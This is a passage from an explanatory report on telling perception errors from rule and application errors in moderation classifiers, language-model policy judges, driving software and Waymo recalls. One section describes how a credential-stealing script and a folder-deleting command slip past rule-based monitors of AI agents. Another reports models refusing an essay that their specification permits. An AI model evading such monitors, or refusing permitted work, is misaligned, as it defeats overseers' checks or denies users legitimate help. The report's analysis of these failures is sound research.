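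The software correctly matched the user's cartoon to the one in the bank. But the policy forbids support for dangerous organisations, and the cartoon did not support any, so the system acted on a false value. A person made this perception error, and the software repeated it for every copy of the image. The rule was not at fault, and the Oversight Board found that unclear policies had nothing to do with the removal. Testing only whether the software matched identical images would not have revealed the error.

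Users appealed 215 of these removals, and reviewers reversed 210 of them (about 98%). Since the appeals all concerned the same picture, they amount to a crude poll of Meta's reviewers, and the level of agreement makes it hard to call the cartoon an indeterminate case. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later. Meta has since begun testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find such mistakes in its banks, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

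### What reversal figures leave out

After the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each policy and the proportion that human reviewers later reversed. After the cartoon case, the Board asked for the image banks' error rates by policy, which Meta did not measure at the time. Meta knew how many copies of the cartoon it had removed but barred the Board from disclosing the number, saying that this figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems.

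Under the EU's Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must publish regular reports on their moderation. The reports must cover user complaints, the number of decisions reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools. The European Commission has prescribed a common template, with the first reports using it due in early 2026. The template makes platforms easier to compare, but the required figures do not show whether a problem lies in the classifier or in the rule it applies.

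Two hypothetical platforms each receive 1,000 appeals against automated removals and reverse 300 of them. On the first, the classifier made 300 plain mistakes, and reviewers caught them all. On the second, it made 100 plain mistakes, which reviewers also caught. Another 400 appeals on the second platform concern posts on which reviewers are evenly split, so about 200 of those succeed, depending on who reads them. Both platforms have a reversal rate of 30%, but the first needs a better classifier, while the second would gain more from a clearer policy.

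Specification errors may not appear in the figures. If a moderator in 2016 had reviewed an appeal about the napalm photograph and followed the training, the removal would have stood, and the company would have counted it as correct. Harmful posts that the classifier missed don't appear either, because the figures come from appeals against removals. A single mistake can also be counted many times, as the 210 reversals of one banking decision show.

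Random audits avoid some of these problems because the platform chooses which posts to check instead of waiting for users to complain. But an auditor who applies the same rule as the classifier will approve every removal that the rule wrongly requires.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Most moderation classifiers have never been given the policy they enforce. Their developers collect thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, and the classifier infers a boundary from them. When the policy changes, somebody has to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

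A language model can instead take the written policy as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely downloadable models that do this. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a classification and its reasoning. The developer can then edit the policy and rerun the same content without retraining the model. OpenAI modeled them on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding agreement with human experts who had judged content under a policy. Like Balagopalan and colleagues' normative group, these experts knew the rule when they gave their labels.

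OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test that gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. These scores are modest, but the measure is strict. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 93% of the time on each policy would get all ten right only about 48% of the time. On an older public moderation dataset, both models scored 82.9% on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than models that reason from the policy.

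None of these scores shows how many of the mismatches were mistakes. The reference labels give one right answer per policy, so an indeterminate case counts against the model whenever the model gives the other answer.

These models also make it harder to locate an error. A model that removes the breast cancer post may have failed to read the Portuguese text, which is a perception error, or it may have read the text and overlooked the exception in the policy, which is an application error. Both errors produce the same classification. The written reasoning may help an investigator, but it is not a reliable record of *p̂*. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret.

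### Does disagreement point to the rule or the reader?

Developers can give the same policy to several language models and look for clauses on which the models disagree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to model specifications, the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave.

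The researchers generated more than 400,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. One of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote a scale of possible answers to each request, and the researchers used the scale to score every answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. For each request, they calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement.

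Three models judged by majority vote whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. All five models broke the specification on 1.1% of requests in a random sample and on 5.1% of requests where the five disagreed strongly. Within the second set, the rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the specification is often at fault in these cases. If five models try very different answers and every one breaks the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy the rules. For example, they found that one principle requires models to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict risky information. For some requests that might come from a researcher, refusing breaks the first principle and helping breaks the others. In the terms used here, this is a specification error, because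 the rules conflict even for a model that knows all the facts.

The inference is less reliable for counting such errors, because the judges also disagreed with each other. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the failure rate rises from 9.7% to 49.4%, so the estimated number of faults varies fivefold with the voting rule. Disagreement is useful mainly for choosing which clauses a person should reread.

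Two judges disagreed about a home-school science curriculum that a model wrote for a parent who wanted evolution and climate change left out. One passed it because everything in it was true, while the other failed it because leaving out well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. Both readings are defensible, and the specification did not settle whether an omission can breach accuracy. The researchers checked such disputes and attributed most of them to differing interpretations rather than to a judge missing something.

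He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the effect of the rule from the effect of the reader in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They asked five open-weight models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%.

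A single dissent among five could come from one weak reader, so the size of the split matters. He and colleagues measure it with Shannon entropy:

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of readers who reach verdict *y*. With logarithms to base 2 and a yes-or-no verdict, *D* is 0 when all five readers agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

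The researchers then kept the five most disputed rules and the models fixed, and changed only the instructions for interpreting the rules. They told every model to follow the same strategy from a set of 12 based on legal practice, such as reading the rule narrowly or reading it broadly in line with its purpose. Average entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. The models were no more capable than before, so at least part of the original disagreement came from rules that allow several readings. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

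This does not show that the new verdicts were better. An instruction to read every rule narrowly might produce agreement simply because nearly every response would then comply. A developer needs more evidence to tell whether the rule or the reader is at fault. If one model gives different verdicts when it reads the same post and policy twice, the reader is unreliable. If several models are each consistent but reach opposite verdicts, and each can cite words in the policy, the wording is the more likely cause. If well-informed people also stay divided after reading the models' arguments, the case is probably indeterminate. Clearer wording may then settle it, or the policy can name someone to decide.

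Agreement is poor evidence that a rule is right. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they were supposed to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. A panel of moderators trained the way Facebook trained its staff in 2016 would presumably have agreed unanimously to remove the napalm photograph.

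## Finding which part failed by replacing one part at a time

A log may show that *p̂* differed from *p* without establishing that the difference caused the harm. For example, a car can misread a bus's lamps and then hit a child it would have hit anyway. To find the cause, an investigator can run a substitution test, which involves replacing one part of the system with a trusted version, rerunning the failure and checking whether the harm still occurs.

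### Replaying a crash

Suppose a simulated car has hit a child near a school bus, and the investigator can repeat the scene.

1. Replay the scene unchanged a few times. If the crash happens only sometimes, a later run without a crash may be luck.
2. Give the rule the true values *p* instead of the estimates *p̂*, and leave everything else alone. If the crash disappears, correct perception would have prevented it. If it persists, the rule or its application is at fault, unless nothing the car did could have helped.
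3. Restore the estimates and replace the rule with one that the investigator trusts, such as Pennsylvania's requirement to wait until the children are safe.
4. Restore the original rule and replace the decision step with a simple program that does exactly what *R*(*p̂*) demands. If the crash disappears, the car made an application error.
5. If no single replacement prevents the crash, try combinations.

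If the planning software works properly, and some repair to the facts or the rule would have prevented the crash, there are four possible outcomes.

| True facts alone prevent the crash? | A better rule alone prevents it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The lamps are flashing, but the car does not detect the bus at all. |
| No | Yes | The lamps go off early. The car detects this and moves off while a child is crossing. |
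| Yes | Yes | The car detects the bus but misses its flashing lamps. A rule to pass every stopped school bus at walking pace would also have saved the child. |
| No | No, but both together do | The lamps go off early, and the car has not detected the bus. |

The walking-pace example contains only a perception error, because *R* requires a stop given the true facts, and stopping is safe. The slower rule would have helped by compensating for the classifier's mistake, so preventing a crash by replacing the rule doesn't prove that the old rule was wrong. The evidence for a specification error is a crash that still happens when the car has the true facts and follows the rule.

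Replacing the rule can also make a repair look better than it is. The fact that the children are safe would be hard for a car to detect. If the investigator supplies it, the replay shows what Pennsylvania's rule would achieve with perfect perception. A fairer replay would use a real pedestrian classifier.

### Why shares of blame are a convention

After a crash, an insurer or a manager may want to know what percentage of the blame belongs to the classifier. One way to calculate a percentage is the Shapley value, from game theory. It considers every order in which engineers could repair the parts, and credits each part with the average difference that its repair makes. Let *v* be 1 if a set of repairs prevents the crash and 0 if it doesn't. With two parts, the classifier's share is:

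½ [*v*(facts) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(rule)]

If either repair would prevent the crash, this gives ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1), or 50%. If preventing the crash takes both repairs, it gives ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0), which is also 50%. Yet the two cases call for different decisions. The company can choose the cheaper repair if either is enough, but if both are necessary, making only one leaves the child in as much danger as before.

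Another convention attributes the whole failure to the earliest faulty stage, which is the classifier in both situations. The replays show only which repairs prevent the crash, so they can't show which convention is correct. A safety case would be more informative if it reported how many failures had each of the four outcomes.

### Substitution in driving simulators

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers (the software that steers and brakes) into 54 scenarios. The simulated car's perception produced numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead and its own offset from the middle of the lane, instead of yes-or-no predicates.

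With true values from the simulator, the car finished all 54 scenarios safely. With learned vision models, it collided or left its lane in 45 of them, and the nine safe runs were all in clear weather. Using the true values would therefore have prevented all 45 failures. The researchers chose extreme fog and rain for the other five weather conditions, so the failure rate is not an estimate of how often such a car would fail on ordinary roads.

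The researchers then added a correction step that doesn't need the true state while the car is driving. It builds on perception contracts, which are stated limits on how far a classifier's output may differ from the truth. Using about 5,000 recorded pairs of true states and vision outputs, they trained a network to list the states that could have produced a given output. The car then acts as if the riskiest state on the list were the real one. This recovered 33 of the 45 failures, or 73%. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with true observations, so the improvement didn't come simply from driving very slowly.

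The other 12 scenarios stayed unsafe because the list did not always include the true state. On data held out from training, the list included it 91.2% of the time.

However, nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller, and the other three involved a second one. The third controller, with the same correction step, was safe in all 18 combinations of road and weather. So either true observations or the third controller would apparently have prevented these failures, although Miao and colleagues attribute them to the correction step's list. Changing the controller also changes the images the camera records, because the car passes through different positions, so this comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the controller's effect.

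Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, had earlier used imaginary classifiers to narrow the search for dangerous mistakes. They simulated an emergency braking system twice, once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. If a starting speed and distance lead to a collision even with the perfect classifier, the rest of the system is at fault. If the car is safe even with the classifier that is always wrong, the classifier's mistakes seem not to matter there. The researchers looked for misclassified images only in the "region of uncertainty", where the car is safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the other.

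In one simulation, a car approached a stationary vehicle, using radar within 30 metres and an image classifier beyond that. A misclassified image led to a collision when the car started 40 metres away at 25 miles per hour, but was harmless when it started 45 metres away at the same speed. The researchers reran another collision after moving the stationary vehicle sideways in the image so that the classifier recognised it, and the car stopped in time.

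A classifier that is sometimes wrong can be more dangerous than one that is always wrong. A car that never detects a school bus might pass it before any child steps out, while a car that detects the bus, stops and then fails to detect its lamps might set off just as a child crosses. Testers who search only the region of uncertainty could miss harm from such intermittent errors.

### Repairs that interact

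Substitution can also show which component a team should improve first. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues tried this on a system that captions photographs in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016). A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a ranker picks the best one. The researchers paid crowdworkers to correct each component's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output.

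Without corrections, people found 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 images satisfactory. Correcting only the detector raised this to 68.0%, only the language model to 59.3%, and only the ranker to 73.6%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker. Correcting all three raised the figure to 86.9%.

The repairs interacted on individual images, even though their separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything. For example, the detector listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the workers removed the word. The language model then treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person, which was worse than the original. Across all the images, correcting only the detector's activity words, such as "holding", reduced the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8%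 to 57.1%.

Better perception can cause new crashes, as in the earlier example of the flashing lamps. Investigators who replay only past failures would miss these crashes, so they should also replay some of the runs that went well.

About 13% of the captions were still unsatisfactory after every repair. One reason was that the detector could use only 1,000 words. "Guitar" was not among them, so no correction within that vocabulary could add it to the language model's input. Similarly, a car whose only predicates concern the bus and its lamps cannot represent a child in the road, however accurate its estimates are.

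### When one model perceives and decides

Multimodal models, which take both images and text, often go from a picture to an answer without producing a *p̂* that an investigator could replace. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) gave five models physics and geometry problems with diagrams, then replaced each diagram with an accurate caption written by a person.

In physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the problems it had failed, but LLaMA-4 Maverick solved only 7%. In geometry, the five models solved between 33% and 58% of the problems they had failed. The remaining failures suggest errors in reasoning. But the researchers count the principles a diagram shows as part of perception, so an accurate caption may also supply some of the physics.

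The recovery figures also don't count new mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 54% of its geometry failures, but its overall geometry accuracy rose only from 65% to 67%, so it must have failed many problems when given the caption that it had solved when given the diagram. Some of these changes may be due to chance, so a replay with nothing changed is a useful baseline.

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, looked inside the model for the stage that failed. The models had to judge whether a construction worker was close enough to an excavator to be in danger. Zhou edited 355 scenes so that the same worker appeared near the machine in one picture and well clear of it in another. One of the two models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrongly answered "hazard" for 263 of the 355 pictures with a distant worker.

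To diagnose these false alarms, Zhou trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact about the picture from the model's internal activations. Each false alarm went to the earliest stage that failed:

- In 22 cases, the probes did not find the worker or the excavator (perception).
- In 47, they found both, but the probe for distance gave the wrong answer (relation).
- In 154, these probes were all correct, but the model's answer was wrong (reasoning).
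- Zhou assigned the remaining 40 to a final "decision" stage.

The definitions of the first three stages seem to cover every error, so it's unclear how the last 40 differ. In this report's terms, the 69 perception and relation failures are perception errors. The other 194, about 74%, look like application errors, because the instructions defined the hazard by the worker's position and the model apparently had that information.

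The word "apparently" is needed because a probe can show that information is decodable from the activations, but not that the model used it. The probes found workers almost perfectly, yet when asked directly, the model confirmed a visible worker in only 55% of the distant pictures. The split also depends on the quality of the probe. The distance probe was right only about 75% of the time, and it did little better than chance on unedited photographs. A better probe could move errors from "relation" to "reasoning" without any change to the model.

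Zhou's interventions are stronger evidence because they changed the scenes and reran the model. When Zhou removed the worker from the same scenes, Qwen's rate of "hazard" answers fell from 76% to 11%. Adding a distant worker raised the model's hazard score 2.4 times as much as then moving that worker into the danger zone. The model evidently responded more to a worker and an excavator being in the same scene than to the distance between them.

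Zhou also altered the model's activations whenever the distance probe indicated that the worker was far away. The share of distant workers that the model correctly called safe rose from 22% to 58%, while its sensitivity to real hazards fell from 86% to 78%. Adjusting the answer threshold to reach the same sensitivity would have raised that share to only 36%. So the information about distance could improve the decision, at least on these edited pictures. The same method didn't change any of the other model's (InternVL3.5-8B) answers.

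### Supplying the right rules

The benchmark *RuleTrek* includes a substitution test for rules. AI agents solved problems either by finding the applicable rules in the original documents or by using a set of rules that experts had checked. GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest in both conditions, but its score rose only from 55.29 to 60.43 out of 100 with the checked rules. The remaining losses include mistakes in applying the rules and mistakes about the facts, because the agents still had to gather the facts from scattered files.

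Supplying the rules did not help in every domain. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 72.0 on game tasks without the rules and 69.2 with them, and it scored about 25 on PostgreSQL tasks either way. In one game task, Qwen3.8-Flash found the correct rule about a protective ward but kept treating the ward as active after its first use had consumed it.

The benchmark labels choosing the wrong rules as the earliest decisive error in 54.9% of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures, but supplying the right rules recovered only about 5 of the 45 points the model had lost. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the scores also depend on the quality of the reasoning. Still, the gap suggests that many failed attempts also contained a later error, or would have if the agent had started with the right rules. A team that relied on the labels would probably expect too much from better rule selection.

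### Repairing the rule when the facts were wrong

A developer often knows only that the system blocked something safe or allowed something harmful. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that revises rules using sessions labelled safe or unsafe. The rules apply to AI agents that run code or control household robots. Each rule combines predicates such as "makes a network call", which small programs compute from a record of the agent's session. AutoSpec widens a rule that misses an unsafe session and narrows one that flags a safe session, for example by adding an exception. It tries many edits and keeps the one that scores best on the labelled sessions.

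On 291 sessions, the tool raised the F1 score from 0.70 with expert-written rules to 0.98 for code, and from 0.49 to 0.93 for robots. On the 30% of tasks that the researchers kept out of the revision process, the new rules scored 0.96 for code and 0.84 for robots.

AutoSpec changes only how a rule combines predicates, not how a program computes them, so it treats every mistake as a specification error. However, two of the paper's examples look more like perception errors.

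In one example, a rule blocks network calls except those by package managers, which install software. A script that steals credentials reaches the network through another program, and the network-call predicate is wrongly evaluated as false. If the predicate had been evaluated correctly, the existing rule would have blocked the script. AutoSpec instead adds a branch that blocks sessions in which the agent reads credentials and contacts an outside host. This catches the script, but another script could still send out private photographs by the same route.

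In the other example, a rule blocks destructive file operations unless they affect temporary files. The predicate for destructive operations misses a Python command that deletes whole folders, so AutoSpec adds a separate branch for that command. The new branch has no exception for temporary files, and the rule now blocks harmless clean-ups. Correcting the predicate would have kept the exception. (If the developers had defined the predicate as a fixed list of commands, its value would have been correct and the error would lie in the rule.)

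Narrowing a rule to compensate for perception errors can be more dangerous. Suppose a driverless car keeps stopping for parked school buses because its classifier mistakes reflections of the setting sun for flashing lamps. A tool that can only edit rules might add the exception "unless the sun is low". The needless stops would end, but the car would also drive past children at sunset when the lamps really were flashing. The exception would remain even if a later version of the classifier no longer made the mistake.

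A substitution test before each edit would prevent this. For each mistake, a person would enter the true predicate values and rerun the old rule. If the result is now correct, the developers should repair the predicate, or at least record that the new rule compensates for a known fault. Only the mistakes that persist call for a different rule. Ma and colleagues' tests used 16 to 24 predicates per domain, so checking the values would take some work, but only for the sessions that the rules got wrong. The researchers suggest using the mistakes that AutoSpec cannot resolve to find gaps in the set of predicates, but this would miss both of these faulty predicates because AutoSpec resolved both mistakes.

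### Where replays break down

Simulators make substitution easy because they contain the true state of every object. After a real crash, investigators have to reconstruct that state, and the car may have recorded too little of *p̂* to compare with it.

A recording also stops being a valid replay once the car acts differently. Suppose investigators feed the true lamp values into the software, and the car now brakes two seconds earlier. The recorded video still shows the bus approaching at the old speed, and the driver behind can't react to the new braking. A simulator can redraw the scene, but the result depends on how well it models that driver and the child. This matters little for a single decision to brake, but much more for a rule such as *R*, which may have to hold the car in place for a minute while people move around it.

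In content moderation, by contrast, a post stays the same however often a platform tests it, so the replay can be exact. But the rule's predicates may have no agreed true value. When one doesn't, the tester can run the rule once with the predicate set to 1 and once with it set to 0. If both results are acceptable, the disagreement does no harm in that case. If only one is acceptable, somebody has to decide how the concept applies before anyone can say that the classifier was wrong.

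## Driving: what recalls and crash reports reveal

People outside a driverless-car company can seldom rerun one of its crashes, so they depend on official records. In the United States, most of these come from two federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes nonbinding recommendations. The manufacturer fills out the NHTSA form for a recall, so the report gives the manufacturer's account of what went wrong. For a driverless car, a recall often means only a software update.

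Most of the recalls below come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, partly because its cars drive so much. By October 2025 they were covering about two million miles a week.

### Why cars drove off while the bus was still loading

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation. That December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

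1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm.
2. The software determines that the car may be impeding the school bus or another "priority vehicle", such as a public bus.
3. A feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles takes precedence, and the car moves off before the school bus has switched off its lights or retracted its arm.

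This feature had been in the software for some time, but Waymo says the cars began to drive off only after a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Most cars received that release in mid-September. The remedy, which Waymo installed between 5 and 17 November, now gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

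Two predicates matter here, "there is an active school bus ahead" and "the car is impeding a priority vehicle".

| Active school bus? | Impeding a priority vehicle? | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Stay | Stay |
| Yes | Yes | Go | Stay |

The software evidently got the first predicate right, since the cars slowed or stopped, but it may have got the second wrong. A bus loading children isn't waiting for anyone to clear the road, so if the software registered that bus as impeded, it made a perception error, acting on (1, 1) when the truth was (1, 0). With the correct values, even the old ranking would have kept the car in place.

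The old ranking was also wrong. If a city bus really had been stuck behind the Waymo car, the true facts would have been (1, 1), and the old ranking would have sent the car past the children, which would be a specification error. Some incidents may have been of this kind, because Waymo's description includes other priority vehicles, but the filing doesn't give a number.

Where the school bus itself triggered the feature, either better predictions or the new ranking would probably have been enough to stop the cars driving off. The August release was a little like a substitution test in reverse, because it changed the prediction method but kept the ranking. The cars then started to drive off, which suggests that better predictions alone would have stopped them. The evidence that the new ranking alone would have stopped them is less direct, because the November update also changed other parts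 of the cars' behaviour around school buses.

This account depends on Waymo's claim that the behaviour was new. Its first known case dates from 22 September 2025, but when NHTSA opened its investigation, it considered it likely that similar incidents had happened before, given how many miles the cars had driven. If Waymo is right, a reviewer could have tested the old ranking before August and found no problem, because the software rarely triggered it near a school bus. The change to the predictor would then have made the old rule dangerous, so a safety case could have relied on the earlier evidence for the rule only while the predictor stayed the same.

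### A wrong answer from a remote human

Waymo's cars can also request help from a person. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes one such request. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

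The prompt contains both predicates of *R* almost word for word. The agent answered no when the correct answer was yes, and the car acted on that answer, so this was a perception error made by a person. The new ranking requires the car to stay put for an active school bus, so it could not have helped after the agent reported that there wasn't one.

A remote agent who answers while traffic waits can't replay the video as an annotator can, and is more like a second classifier with its own error rate. Suppose cars send remote agents queries about 1,000 buses whose signals are active, and the agents answer 99% of them correctly. Ten cars that were safely stopped will then drive past a loading bus.

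The preliminary report does not cover what the agent could see, how long the agent took to look, or what the car's own software estimated before the car requested help. The right fix depends on these details. If the agent saw a still image captured between two flashes, the video feed needs improvement. If the agent was careless, the fix is training or a second opinion. If the car's cameras were still registering flashing lamps, the design allowed a single answer from a person to override them. Waymo could then change the rule so that the car leaves only when the agent's answer matches the software's estimate, which would prevent some of these errors without improving anyone's perception. However, more cars would stay stopped in the road unnecessarily.

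### Incidents after the remedy

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the November updates had meaningfully improved performance, according to *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025). Austin's school district was not convinced. It had documented 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence against the updates, since some cars did not receive them until 17 November. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials knew of at least three incidents after that date.

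In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one incident that Austin documented, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

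NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents came after the remedy shows that the remedy didn't end the problem, but the rate of incidents may still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the remedy is much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old software caused 10 incidents in two months and the new software caused 15 in the next ten months. Then 60% of the incidents came after the remedy, yet the monthly rate fell by 70%.

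Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, later changes may have fixed what the first remedy did not. But that period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas those from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. He also cautions, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, against guessing the root cause before the NTSB has finished its investigation.

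With that caution, the Austin case suggests why fixing one kind of error may not be enough. Waymo changed a ranking, and two months later a car passed a bus because a predicate had a false value. Nobody has established how many of the later incidents resemble that one. Some may have come from classifiers that missed the bus, from other rules, or from a remedy that didn't fully work.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, according to Koopman. A pause would have protected the children while Waymo found out which part was at fault.

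Federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car did hit a child. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, and Waymo reported minor injuries. While the SUV hid the child, an estimate that no child was about to cross would have been false, but no classifier could have corrected it from the images alone. A rule to drive more slowly past double-parked cars at school drop-off time might have helped. The investigators will have to determine whether this car was already driving slowly enough.

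### How much other recall reports reveal

Waymo's other recall reports vary in how far they support a diagnosis. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software involved in collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, and lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo blames either how its automated driving system (ADS) detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". If the sensors missed a thin chain, that was a perception error, but if the software registered the chain and the car drove into it anyway, the fault lies in the rule or in the planning software. The 16 collisions may include both kinds, but the filing doesn't show which were which. It describes the remedy only as "a new software update", so a reader can't tell which part Waymo repaired.

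An earlier filing gives a clearer case. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says the software may have incorrectly predicted the towed vehicle's motion. The pickup stayed at the same angle, unlike a driver who has yet to decide whether to turn, so an investigator can compare the predicted path with the actual one. This looks like a perception error, because a car that predicted the path correctly would have needed only an ordinary rule against hitting vehicles. The second collision adds little evidence, because both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake about the same pickup.

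The most useful filing concerns a wooden utility pole, which a Waymo car hit in a Phoenix alley in May 2024 while it was pulling over. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a collision could occur only if four things were true at once:

- the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
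- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Because all four conditions had to be true, changing any one of them, such as by correcting the map or raising the damage score, would have prevented the crash. Waymo updated both the map and the software. The first two conditions look like perception errors, if the map counts as a source of estimates and the score is supposed to reflect how much damage a collision would do. The filing doesn't explain why a utility pole received a low score. One could also object to any rule that lets a car drive into a solid object because of a single low score. The software update may have changed that rule, since Waymo says it improved the "response" to poles.

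In other cases the car detected the danger and did the wrong thing. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This was a specification error if the software's rule was to slow down for such water, or an application error if the rule was to stop. The word "potentially" allows a third reading, in which the software underestimated the probability of deep water and its threshold for stopping was too high. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from roads and weather with a higher risk of flooding, which works under all three readings.

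In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, some past ramp closure signs and others between cones. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had put too high a priority on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the zone. That is a specification error, a perception error, or both. The remedy addressed both by improving recognition and giving construction zones a higher priority. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a zone, which limits the harm when the classifier is unsure.

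Every car had the new software by the end of June, but Waymo cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and is still working on a remedy. So even a repair aimed at both perception and specification errors can fail to prevent further incidents, although the autumn incidents may have had different causes from those in spring.

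Waymo's other November recall involved a police officer directing traffic. A car followed the officer's directions, something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An officer's order still applies when the officer is hidden from view. If the software concluded that the order had ended because it could no longer see the officer, it made a perception error about the order, even if it correctly registered that nobody was visible. Waymo had already updated the software by 6 November.

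### The Tempe crash, second by second

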